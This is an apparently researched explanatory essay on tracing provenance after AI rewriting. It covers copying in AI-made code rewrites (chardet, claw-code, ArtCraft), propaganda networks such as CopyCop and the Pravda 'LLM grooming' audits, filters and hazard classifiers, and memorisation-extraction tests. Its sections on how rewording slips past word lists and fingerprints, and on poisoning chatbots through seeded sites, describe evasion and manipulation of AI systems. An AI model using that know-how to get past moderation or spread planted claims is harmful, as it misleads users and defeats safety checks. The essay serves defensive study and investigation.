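Shared errors can reveal copying in code, as they do in articles, because no specification requires a mistake. Suppose an old library identifies one kind of Hebrew text as Greek because of a slip in a table. If the rewrite makes the same error and independent libraries don't, the code's function doesn't explain the match. Harmless oddities can also be evidence, such as a misspelled internal name, code that never runs, or a threshold of 0.37 where anything from 0.3 to 0.4 would have worked.

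Shared errors can have an innocent explanation in software that they lack in articles. Users come to rely on a program's quirks, so a developer who wants to replace it may reproduce them on purpose. The original project's tests may also list a wrong answer as the expected one, and an agent working from those tests would reproduce the bug without opening the code. Shared errors are therefore most telling when no test, manual or bug report mentions them.

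The reviewer also has to check whether the quirk in both programs came from an older program. Models tend to repeat certain mistakes, and a mistake that a model makes in many unrelated projects is weak evidence that any one of them was copied.

Finding no sign of copying means less for code than for an article, because an agent that tests and repairs its own work may remove inherited bugs, especially if it is told to make the program more accurate.

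### Reading the development record

A project's version history shows when each piece of code was added and in what form. Code that develops in stages, with false starts and corrections, is more consistent with new development than code that appears complete in the first commit. Plans and agent session logs can also show which files the agent opened, what the developer asked for and what the tests were.

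An instruction not to copy is useful evidence of intent, but a model can't reliably avoid particular training documents on request. Questioning the model later can't replace a log either. In *Recreating Adobe*, Guadamuz (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 about reverse engineering, and its reply included a warning that it could not always tell whether its code resembled code from its training.

The developer usually chooses which records to publish, so the reviewer should ask for complete logs and compare them with the version history. Human clean rooms have the same problem. Tso suspects that in some of them, people quietly rewrote the code whenever it was too close to the original, and that this would be hard to prove. He thinks AI mainly makes this easier to do at scale.

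### The chardet rewrite

Chardet is a Python library that detects the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL (Lesser General Public License). Any program, including a commercial one, may use an LGPL library, but modified versions of the library must stay under the same licence.

Pilgrim withdrew from public life online in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has made every release since July 2012. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* credits Blanchard with nearly 700 contributions and the next most active contributor with 48. Blanchard had long wanted a different licence, partly because Python's standard library accepts only permissively licensed code. In 2021 he wrote that he would change it if he could, but that this was impossible because chardet grew out of LGPL code.

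On 2 March 2026 he released version 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT licence. Chardet's *Changelog* (2026) describes it as a "ground-up" rewrite and a drop-in replacement, with the same package name and public functions. It also lists the new version as up to 41 times faster and 96.8% accurate on 2,179 test files, 2.3 percentage points better than version 6.0.0.

Two days later Pilgrim objected on the project's GitHub page that the maintainers had no right to relicense chardet, because modified LGPL code must remain under the LGPL. He wrote that calling the release a complete rewrite made no difference, since they had had "ample exposure" to the original, and that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights.

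Blanchard replied that he had drawn up a design document with Claude for the architecture he wanted. He then began in an empty repository without the old source, told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code, and reviewed and tested each part of the result. He wrote none of the code by hand. He agreed that this was not a traditional clean room, because he knew the old code thoroughly, but he called the clean room "a means to an end" and said that measurement could show the new code was independent.

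He measured the similarity with JPlag. Version 7.0.0 of chardet had a maximum similarity of 1.29% with the previous release and 0.64% with version 1.1. Other pairs of releases mostly scored between 80% and 93%.

Version 7.0.0 clearly differs from the ordinary maintenance shown in that baseline, but the baseline doesn't show what an independent encoding detector would score, or what a model would produce if asked to rewrite chardet thoroughly. A more useful comparison would add a competing library such as charset-normalizer and several deliberate rewrites of the old chardet. The 1.29% figure favours Blanchard because it is far below the 22% median for the redesigned face-swapping program, but the programs and measurements differ too much for the gap to prove independence.

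Willison noticed that the project's published plan shows Claude consulted one file from the old code, metadata/charsets.py, which lists character sets and their properties. This doesn't fit well with a statement that the process had no access to the old source. But the file mostly contains facts that any encoding detector needs, so reading it may not have carried much of anyone's expression into the new version. A reviewer would check whether the old and new lists share mistakes, unusual groupings or an arbitrary order.

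Claude had probably also trained on chardet, a popular open-source library about twenty years old. Willison calls this very likely but impossible to confirm from outside Anthropic. If it is true, starting from an empty repository did not fully separate the model from the original code, though that doesn't show that Claude reproduced any of it.

### The two sides of the chardet dispute

Blanchard's best argument is that the LGPL binds people who distribute the old code or something derived from it, and nobody has identified either in version 7.0.0. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the current versions of the GPL and LGPL, took this view in comments that Willison quotes. He saw no basis for requiring the LGPL because, as far as he knew, neither Pilgrim nor anyone else had identified surviving copyrightable material or another workable theory of violation. He added that he would probably not have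 chosen the MIT licence himself.

The technical changes also support Blanchard. Rewording an old program doesn't normally make it dozens of times faster, so the new version probably has a substantially different design. Fairness is another argument in his favor. If knowing a program were enough to make later work count as copied, someone who had maintained it for years as a volunteer could never write a competing program, even though copyright doesn't protect the underlying ideas.

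Pilgrim's side can answer that the process lacked every safeguard that would make independence believable. The person who set the architecture had worked on the old code for more than a decade. The model was probably trained on that code too, and it opened one of the old files during the work. A low JPlag score can't make up for this, because thorough rewriting by a model also produces low scores. On this view, someone who discards the usual safeguards should need much stronger evidence than a low similarity score before changing a licence that other contributors relied on.

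The reused name is almost no help in judging whether the code was copied, since anyone can put an old name on new code. But it meant that existing users received the new licence as an ordinary upgrade, and it presented the release as the next version of Pilgrim's project. Corbet thinks a new module with the same functions under a name such as "detectchar" would have caused far less alarm. ShiftMag likewise argues that Blanchard should have started a separate project.

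Who wrote what also matters to the dispute. Debian, a Linux distribution, lists Netscape, the Mozilla Foundation, Pilgrim, Ian Cordasco and Blanchard himself in its copyright file for the older code. Pilgrim wrote the original by translating Mozilla's encoding detector into Python. If any of the old version survived, it might be Blanchard's own work, which he could license as he liked, or Mozilla's, in which case Pilgrim would not have the strongest complaint.

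Willison leans towards thinking the rewrite is legitimate, though he finds both sides credible. Fontana's point seems to me harder to answer if the question is whether specific code was copied.

The measurements make it very unlikely that the code is an edited copy. It could still derive from the original in a subtler way, but this is unproved. Comparing the code function by function, checking the statistical tables and searching for undocumented bugs would do more to settle the question than another similarity score.

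### The Claude Code leak and claw-code

Blanchard rewrote code that anyone could lawfully read. Four weeks later, a developer rewrote code that its owner had never meant to publish.

Anthropic distributes its coding agent, Claude Code, in a compressed form that is hard for people to read. But version 2.1.88, which appeared on 30 March 2026, included a source map, a file that lets a reader reconstruct the original code. According to *Inside Claude Code*, Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain company, noticed the file and published more than 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic withdrew the package, but by then people had made more than 40,000 copies of the code on GitHub.

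Within hours, the developer Sigrid Jin had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to rebuild the core of the program in Python under the name claw-code. Live in the Future's *The Clean Room Doesn't Exist Anymore* calls the result the program's "structural skeleton", including its command line, tool handling and session management.

The README for claw-code calls it a "clean-room Python rewrite" that captures Claude Code's architectural patterns without copying proprietary source. But it also describes a single porting session that began with reading the original's structure and ended with a working program. In a clean-room process, separate people read the original and write the new program. The README is therefore evidence of access to the original, so a reviewer mainly has to judge how much of the original's detailed structure the Python version kept.

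Training is a smaller concern with Claw Code than with chardet, since Codex is very unlikely to have trained on source code that had leaked hours earlier. Comparing tokens is less informative after a change of programming language, and the project later moved to Rust. The reviewer would do better to map the parts of each program and the connections between them, then set aside the arrangements that any coding agent needs. One copy of Claw Code includes a disclaimer that the repository does not claim ownership of the original Claude Code material, but the disclaimer doesn't affect whether the code derives from that material.

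### Why leaked code raises trade-secret law

Unlike copyright, trade-secret law can protect an idea, such as a design or a product plan, so rewritten code that doesn't resemble the original may still use a secret. Liability depends on how someone acquired the information and what they did with it.

The main federal trade secret statute in the United States is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. To qualify as a trade secret under the Act (18 U.S.C. § 1839), information must have economic value because it is not generally known, and its owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret. Misappropriation includes acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft or breach of a duty of confidence, and using a secret without consent while knowing that it came from someone who acquired it improperly. The Act expressly allows reverse engineering and independent derivation.

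Anthropic published Claude Code's source map by mistake, so nobody had to steal the source. Under the Act, a person can still be liable for using a trade secret if, before materially changing their position, they knew or had reason to know that it was a trade secret and that it had reached them by accident or mistake. News of the leak spread quickly, so a developer who started a rewrite that week would find it hard to claim ignorance.

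The harder question is whether there was still a secret to misuse. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the US Supreme Court listed accidental disclosure among the fair ways to discover a secret. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court reversed an order against Andrew Bunner, who had posted a program online that could unlock encrypted DVDs. Many other people had already published the program, so the court found that the information had probably lost its secrecy by then. It added that an obscure or short-lived posting does not necessarily destroy a secret.

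The leaked Claude Code source was copied more than 40,000 times, so its exposure was neither obscure nor short-lived, which would help anyone who used it later. Someone who took it in the first hour is in a weaker position. A developer's position may also depend on which parts of the program they used. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) points out that developers had already reverse-engineered Claude Code before the leak, and that the new information was the roadmap of unreleased features. A reviewer should therefore record when and from whom each developer obtained the code, what they knew about the leak, and which parts they used.

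### ArtCraft and the Adobe programs

In October 2026 the developer Brandon Thomas announced free replacements for seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, Premiere and Acrobat Pro. His company, ArtCraft, built them in the Rust programming language with Claude Opus 5.5. They were unfinished, and TechSpot's *Software is over* reports that early users had trouble with basic functions.

Thomas describes the programs as clean-room replacements. Guadamuz explains that this claim means ArtCraft worked from public specifications and observations of Adobe's software, without using Adobe's code or assets. For example, the Photoshop replacement uses the published PSD specification. But Guadamuz notes that nobody outside the project knows how much of the code Claude wrote or whether the clean-room claim would survive scrutiny.

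News reports use another description. TechSpot refers to "AI-powered reverse engineering", and Rao (2026), in *AI is fomenting an open-source retaliation*, quotes an Ars Technica article that says the same. Both descriptions can be true, because reverse engineering can mean studying a program from outside, by trying inputs and watching what happens, or examining the code inside it. One way to examine the code is to decompile it, which turns the machine code that customers receive back into something like source code. A developer who decompiles a program has had access to its code even without seeing the source files, so ArtCraft's agent logs would matter more than the label it chose.

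The model has less training data to draw on in this case because Adobe keeps its source code private, apart from the 1990 version of Photoshop, which the Computer History Museum published with Adobe's permission. But the open-source image editors GIMP and Krita are available under the GPL, and a model may well have trained on them. A reviewer who compared ArtCraft's code only with Adobe's could miss code copied from a program that Thomas never set out to imitate.

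The ArtCraft programs also imitate the appearance and layout of Adobe's, which a reviewer has to judge from the screens rather than the code. Adobe's terms raise a separate contract question. The copy in ConductAtlas' *Adobe Terms of Use* prohibits customers from using AI tools to reverse engineer, decompile or analyze Adobe's software, and a developer could break that promise without copying any code. ConductAtlas notes that EU law gives users a limited right to decompile software to make other programs work with it, and that a contract can't remove this right.

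The three rewrites differ most in who had seen the original:

| | chardet 7.0.0 | claw-code | ArtCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Open-source library under the LGPL | Private source code, leaked by accident | Seven commercial programs with private source code |
| What the developer saw | The full code, over more than a decade | The leaked code's structure | Public specifications and the running programs, by his account |
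| What the model saw | One old file during the work; probably the whole library in training | The leaked code's structure during the work | Unknown; Adobe's current source is unlikely to have been in training |
| Evidence of independence | JPlag scores and published plans | The developer's statement | The developer's statement |
| Main open question | Whether any protected expression survived | How much detailed structure it kept, and whether it used trade secrets | Whether anyone examined Adobe's code, and how closely the screens match |

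### Claims that a rewrite is immune

Some commentators conclude that the law can no longer be applied to rewrites like these. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* (2026) argues that AI cloning makes copyright in commercial software effectively moot. Live in the Future points out that Anthropic sent takedown notices against direct copies of the leaked code but took no action against claw-code.

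A company may have many reasons for not sending a takedown notice, and its decision is not a legal ruling. Takedown notices under US copyright law also don't cover trade secrets or broken contracts. Walled Culture's article weakens its own conclusion by predicting that the Adobe and Microsoft imitations will face legal challenges.

In March, Corbet expected chardet's new licence to stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers, and he thought further rewrites might eventually lead to a series of conflicting court decisions. Guadamuz in October and Walled Culture in November still described lawsuits over AI-made clones as yet to come. Until a court rules on one, anyone who judges a rewrite "clean" should cite the evidence and not claim that the rewrite is legally immune.

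## Recognising harmful material after rewriting

Editors and code reviewers want to know where something came from, but moderators at a social network or an AI company more often want to know whether the company has already decided to block it, as with a terrorist manual or a known propaganda story. Rewriting the material with a model makes this harder to tell, because most automatic filters recognise only one particular form of it.

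### What each kind of filter recognises

An exact file fingerprint is a short string that software computes from every bit of a file, using a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256. Identical files always have the same fingerprint, and changing one bit produces a completely different one. There are about 10^77 possible SHA-256 fingerprints, so two different files practically never match by chance. False alarms come from mistakes in the list of banned files, for example when someone adds an ordinary news photograph. The filter detects only exact copies of the listed files, so it misses a banned picture even if a messaging app has only compressed it.

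A perceptual fingerprint records roughly how an image looks. The software typically shrinks the image to a small grid, measures the pattern of light and dark, and stores it as a string of bits. To compare two images, it counts the positions at which their strings differ. This count is called the Hamming distance. For example, the strings 10110010 and 10110110 have a distance of 1. PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019, uses 256 bits. If the bits were random, two unrelated images would differ at about 128 positions, so a distance of 20 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

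Real pictures aren't random, though. Unrelated screenshots of text or logos on a white background can have similar fingerprints, and a looser threshold lets in more of these false matches. Apple's 2021 plan to check customers' photos for known child abuse images, which it later dropped, would have alerted a reviewer only after about 30 matches in one account. If each innocent photo had a one in a million chance of matching, about 1% of accounts with 10,000 photos would have at least one false match. Almost none would have 30, unless the owner had taken dozens of near-identical photos of a scene that happened to match.

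An image's perceptual fingerprint still matches after compression, but it doesn't match a new picture of the same subject, because the new picture has a different pattern of light and dark. Similar fingerprints for text tolerate small edits. Like counts of shared word sequences, they fail on a paraphrase because it keeps too few of the original sequences.

Word lists are the cheapest text filters and the easiest to explain to someone whose post was removed. They still work if a rewrite changes the order of the sentences, but not if it replaces or translates the listed words. They also produce many false alarms, because doctors, historians and reporters use the same words as people who mean harm. In 1996, AOL's filter stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word.

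A classifier of meaning learns from texts labelled harmful or harmless. It has the best chance of recognising a paraphrase, since rewording usually leaves the subject and apparent purpose of a text unchanged. Its false alarms are harder to fix than those of a word list, because an article that debunks a rumour is very close in meaning to one that spreads it, and a lecture on poisons may resemble a request for a poison. The classifier may also do badly on languages or topics that were rare in its training texts.

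| Filter | What it recognises | Effect of rewriting | Usual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fingerprint | One particular file | Any change breaks the match | Wrong entries in the list |
| Perceptual fingerprint | The overall look of an image | Minor changes do little; a newly generated image no longer matches | Pictures with simple, similar layouts |
| Word list | Chosen words and phrases | New vocabulary or translation breaks the match | Innocent uses of the same words |
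| Classifier of meaning | Subject and apparent purpose | Often still works, with less certainty | News, teaching, fiction and rebuttals |

Companies often run a filter that needs little compute first, then a more demanding one on whatever it flags. Suppose a service carries a million messages a day, 100 of them harmful. A word list flags 90 of those and 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 harmless messages. A classifier run on the flagged messages then recognises 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others. This leaves human reviewers with about 281 messages to read, of which 81 are harmful. The other ten harmful messages contain no listed word, so they never reach the classifier, and rewritten material is especially likely to be among them.

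### CopyCop

The best-documented case of propaganda rewritten by models is a network of fake news sites with names such as the Miami Chronicle and the London Crier. Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence on cyber threats, named the network CopyCop in *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024). Its analysts found that the operators took articles from Fox News, Al Jazeera, the French outlets La Croix and TV5Monde, and the Russian site Gazeta.ru. A language model then translated or rewrote them, often adding a political slant. By March 2024 the sites had published more than 19,000 articles.

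The operators carelessly left traces of their sources. On one site, more than 90 articles still contained the instructions to the model, and all of them drew on La Croix or TV5Monde. The analysts traced the Cyrillic names of some image files to headlines on Gazeta.ru. When a picture came from a major news site, the text nearly always came from the same article, so a file name could still point to the source after the wording, and even the language, had changed.

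The analysts linked the sites mainly through their servers. Several sites shared TLS certificates, the files that let a browser make a secure connection to a site. Twelve domains also sent visitor data to the same private analytics server, and the analysts traced part of the network to a machine in Russia. These links are better evidence of common ownership than similar articles would be, because unrelated sites may copy the same story, but their owners have no reason to send traffic data to one another's server.

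The first report appeared on 9 May 2024. Over the next three days the network registered nearly all of its 120 new domains, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024). The new sites were mostly on American servers and no longer used the shared analytics, but they reused images. On 17 May two of them published articles with different headlines and text, but both used a picture whose file name contained the headline of an *Epoch Times* article from the day before.

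Identifying the people behind the network took longer. In May 2024 the analysts thought the network was very likely run from Russia, but they called government support or oversight only a realistic possibility. John Mark Dougan, an American living in Russia, said he owned the new domains and denied they were part of a Russian operation. Bernhard and Hock (2026) examined data that hackers had taken from Dougan's devices. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"*, which uses another name for the same network, reports that the data confirms funding by the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Russian think tank with ties to the government. An associate whom earlier reports place in Russian military intelligence regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running the sites. Hacked files can contain forgeries, but these files agree with links that the US Treasury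 had already described.

The number of sites is a poor guide to the number of readers. In June 2024 Recorded Future found that social media users had shared almost none of the machine-written articles, apart from those on one French site. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted more than 300 new sites that year. Of 35 aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own fabricated stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 only republished rewritten news.

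The company still calls CopyCop's impact significant, because its targeted fabrications regularly attract large audiences. In April 2024 the London Crier falsely claimed that Ukraine's President Zelensky had bought a former home of King Charles, and one social media post about it got more than 250,000 views in a day. The rewritten articles seem to serve mostly as padding that makes a site look like a real newspaper. If a filter removed them all, the network would lose most of its pages but very few of its readers. View counts don't show that anyone believed the story. Recorded Future also has some interest in such networks seeming important, because it sells tools for tracking them.

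### The Pravda network

CopyCop's operators rewrite articles before publishing them. The Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, mostly republishes claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and chatbots may then rewrite those claims. The French agency Viginum exposed the network in February 2024. It has about 150 sites in dozens of languages and published an estimated 3.6 million articles that year, but one of its English-language sites averages only 955 visitors a month.

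The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, suspects that the articles are meant for AI models rather than people, and calls the tactic "LLM grooming". The tiny readership fits that theory, but it could also mean that a contractor is paid by the article and has no need to attract readers. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports a test in which ChatGPT and Gemini used material from the network without disclosing its links to Russia.

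The figure that made the network famous comes from *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), an audit for NewsGuard, which rates news sources. Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, presenting each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, about 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it also urged caution. Only 56 answers, or 12%, linked to a Pravda article that made a false claim. The rest of the repeated claims could have come from the many other places that published them.

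Academic researchers got much lower figures. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports an April 2025 test of four chatbots with 13 prompts, five of them from NewsGuard. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) asked five models 6,000 questions and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even when the questions came from Kremlin propaganda, fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with it, and the share was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

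Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports the highest figure of all. In its October 2026 test, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers.

| Study | Questions | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, each in three styles | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 34% of 450 answers |
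| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13 prompts, mostly about obscure claims | Confirming the claim | 5% of 416 answers |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000, from propaganda and ordinary news | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% of answers to propaganda-based questions |
| Global Disinformation Index | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, with or without a caveat | About 70% of 128 answers from each model |

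Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. A data void is a topic that reliable sources hardly cover, so a chatbot that searches the web finds mainly unreliable ones. The Global Disinformation Index deliberately picked such topics, asking, for example, whether Russia had captured the village of Volnoye, which only Russian sources claimed. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, all but a few of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites answered similarly narrow questions. NewsGuard also included requests for misinformation, which most users never make.

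How answers are scored matters almost as much. When asked about Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. A careful newspaper might write the same, but the answer still counts towards the 70%. In the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true 28% of the time and Mistral 48%. That is about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's, much closer to NewsGuard's result.

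The smaller studies are also less precise than their totals suggest. Each of the 13 prompts in the academic test produced 32 answers, so a single badly chosen prompt could account for all 21 answers that supported a false claim. In NewsGuard's audit, each of the 15 claims accounts for almost seven percentage points. Greene and Shapiro make this criticism of previous work in an earlier version of their study, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026). Theirs is the best estimate for questions about Ukraine in general, but their scoring is automatic, and 90,000 answers are too many to check by hand.

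None of these studies measured what real users ask. Most people with a question about the war will probably get a sound answer. Those who ask a chatbot about an obscure rumour are at greater risk, and asking one is a fairly natural way to check a rumour.

A moderator should also ask whether the claim came from a web search or from training. A link to a recent article shows that the chatbot found the page by searching, not that anyone "groomed" the model. Blocking known sites can help with searches, but it has limits. When the Global Disinformation Index barred Claude from 191 sites, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim was 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, too small a difference to mean anything.

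Developers can also remove propaganda before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded the Pravda network's domains, among others, from its training data. Evidence that state media can influence a model through training is stronger for China. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* reports that 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents in one open training dataset (1.64%) matched state-coordinated media. When the researchers trained an open model further on scripted state news, its answers shifted in the government's favour. One of the researchers told Princeton SPIA (2026), the university's school of public affairs, that models "separate the message from the messenger".

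That separation also happens with Russian material. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises the think tank Demos's analysis of 3,000 answers about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outlet. About one in six answers supported the claims and 52% rebutted them. The remaining 31% used the outlet's narratives without attributing them, so a reader could not know there was a source to distrust.

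### Working out where dangerous information came from

A moderator can usually repeat a propaganda claim in order to check it, but each copy of instructions for making a weapon adds to the danger. An investigator who finds such instructions in a model's output still has to find out how they got there. If the user supplied them, there may be a leaked document to trace. If the model memorised them, other users could get them too. If the model assembled them from public facts, there may be no source document to trace.

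The place to start is the session record, including any files the user attached and any web pages the model opened. A specialist can divide the output into separate statements, number them, and look for each one in the input. For example, nine of 12 statements might be in a file the user uploaded and two in standard textbooks, while the specialist can't find the last one anywhere. The output is then mostly a rewrite of the upload, and the investigation can concentrate on the file and the untraced statement.

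For statement 12, the model's developer can search the training data or check whether the model has memorised a particular passage. Distinctive wording or a rare error that also appears in a restricted document would suggest that the model drew on that document, but a correct fact in new wording would not, because the model could have worked it out. To show that a model assembled something itself, the investigator must find a public source for each part and no earlier document that combines them. The second finding is always provisional, because someone may find such a document later.

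The statement may also be wrong. Models invent convincing technical details, and an invented detail is not a leak. Only a qualified expert, with a security clearance if the subject is classified, should judge whether the statement is accurate. The verdict should stay confidential because it would reveal which parts to trust.

Investigators can do all this with very few copies. They should keep one original in restricted storage and record its exact fingerprint, so that a colleague can later confirm which file it is without sharing the text. Reports can refer to "statement 12" without revealing its content. Pasting the text into a search engine, an AI-text detector or another chatbot gives it to another company. Asking the model to produce the answer again creates more hazardous text and may not settle where the first answer came from. A developer can instead measure how probable the existing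 text is under the model, without generating more. The law may forbid investigators to keep any copy of some material, such as child abuse images, and they should report it to the police or an authorised hotline.

### The Progressive case

People were assembling restricted information from public sources long before language models. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had spent months reading published material, touring weapons plants and interviewing scientists and officials, without access to classified documents.

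The US government sued to stop the article. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, unless the government declassifies it. Critics call this the "born secret" doctrine. The government accepted that some of the information was already public, but argued that nobody had published these concepts together before. In *United States v. The Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren agreed that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but barred its publication in March 1979 because he thought it could help another country build a bomb sooner.

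The magazine's side then found that more was public than the government had thought. A researcher found weapons reports on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified them by mistake. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, with much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. No appeals court decided whether the order had been lawful.

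Tracing Morland's information to its sources doesn't show whether the finished article was dangerous, and the same is true of a model's output. An investigator may correctly find that every fact was public and still have to report that the combination was new. The case also shows the risk of trying to enforce secrecy, because by going to court the government told the world that Morland had got something important right.

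### Removing hazardous documents before training

One defence is to remove dangerous material from a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full dataset and others on a version filtered to remove documents that could help with biological weapons. They applied two of the filters described above in sequence, using a word list to flag suspicious documents and then a classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

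The filtered models knew much less about biological threats and did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore this knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about such threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with earlier safeguards added after training. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

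A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt or that a search tool retrieves. Filtering therefore works to stop a model from emitting hazardous information it would otherwise have learned in training, but does little to stop it from rewriting material it is given. Filtering may also be less effective at stopping larger models from assembling such information, because they could infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology that remains in the training data. The researchers can't show how far this would go with models of this size, which they tested largely with multiple-choice questions.

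### Hazard classifiers and account review

A classifier that monitors conversations can also catch supplied material. In August 2025 Anthropic announced one for nuclear weapons, built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. Because the NNSA couldn't share classified information and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations, the NNSA provided a list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to write hundreds of artificial test prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

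A perfect score on a small test doesn't show that false alarms are rare. If n harmless prompts produce no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. For 100 prompts, that is up to 3%, or 30,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. Anthropic did find false alarms once the classifier was running on real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news.

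Anthropic sorted these out by having a model summarise the flagged conversations and then looking at the summaries together. Reviewing an account as a whole works in a similar way. A reviewer can learn almost nothing from one question about uranium, but may learn a great deal from weeks of questions that move steadily towards a weapon. This kind of review reduces privacy, because someone has to read the conversations of people who will mostly turn out to be innocent.

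Account review has also exposed propaganda operations. InternetUA reports that OpenAI blocked accounts linked to the Russian network Rybar, which had used ChatGPT to write material for influence campaigns. In October 2025 OpenAI said that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of various kinds since February 2024, but the number it missed is unknown. Account review also requires the provider to be able to see the account. Recorded Future believes that CopyCop now runs models on its own servers, where no provider can suspend it, though its analysts think these models also make the operators more likely to leave stray machine-written text in their articles.

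Technology companies exchange fingerprints of terrorist images and videos through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, so each can block a known file without receiving a copy from the others. Threat reports also list a network's domains, servers and habits, which lets other platforms look for the same signs. The operators probably read these reports, since CopyCop stopped using its shared analytics server within days of the first report.

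## Testing whether a model has memorised a work

An outsider can sometimes confirm that a model was trained on a work by getting the model to reproduce a long passage that was not in the prompt, although Willison thought that nobody outside Anthropic could confirm whether Claude had trained on chardet. Researchers have tried this test mostly with books, but it also works for a news archive, a program or a restricted report.

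### The standard test

The tester takes a 100-token passage from the work and prompts the model with the first 50 tokens, called the prefix. The model continues the prefix, choosing the most likely token at each step, and the tester compares the result with the remaining 50 tokens of the passage, called the suffix. Under the usual rule, only an exact match counts as extraction.

Fifty tokens are about 37 words of English. Each extra word multiplies the ways a sentence could have continued, so a chance match of that length is very unlikely.

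The test suits base models, which continue whatever text they receive. Developers train chatbots further to answer people, so a chatbot tends to reply to the passage rather than continue it. Researchers use a different procedure to test chatbots.

The standard test has the model always choose the most likely token, so it gives only a yes or no, which can mislead. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Under ordinary settings, which choose tokens partly by chance, Llama 1 13B completes one passage word for word about 14% of the time. The standard test still records a failure for this passage, because the continuation made of the most likely tokens differs slightly from the original.

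### Counting the attempts

A fuller test asks how probable the exact suffix is. That probability, q, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it:

q = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₅₀

Even if the model gave each of the passage's 50 tokens a 90% chance, q would be only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Anyone who has the model's weights can compute q in a single pass over the passage, without generating any text. Users of a commercial service usually can't see the probabilities, so they have to prompt the model repeatedly and count how often it reproduces the passage.

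If one attempt reproduces the suffix with probability q, then n independent attempts reproduce it at least once with probability:

1 − (1 − q)^n

For q = 0.01 and n = 230, this is 1 − 0.99^230, or about 90%. Raising it to 95% takes about 300 attempts.

A report of an extraction should state the number of attempts. One success in three tries and one in 3,000 may both show memorisation, but only the first is evidence that ordinary users will come across the text. Someone without the book also couldn't tell which of 230 continuations was the real one. The number of attempts matters even when they all fail. After 230 failures, a tester can be fairly confident that the chance of extracting the text on a single attempt is below 1%, but only for that prompt and those settings.

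### Copies with small differences

Requiring an exact match is strict, since a passage with one dash moved is still a copy. Cooper and colleagues' 2026 study also counts near-verbatim copies, which differ from the suffix by at most five single-token insertions, deletions or replacements. The measure adds up the probabilities of all versions within that limit.

There are far too many versions to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing at most two of the 50 tokens gives more than a trillion versions. Estimating a small total probability by sampling can take 100,000 attempts per passage. The researchers instead follow the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and add up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the original. This sum is a lower bound on the true total, and computing it takes about as much computation as generating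 20 samples.

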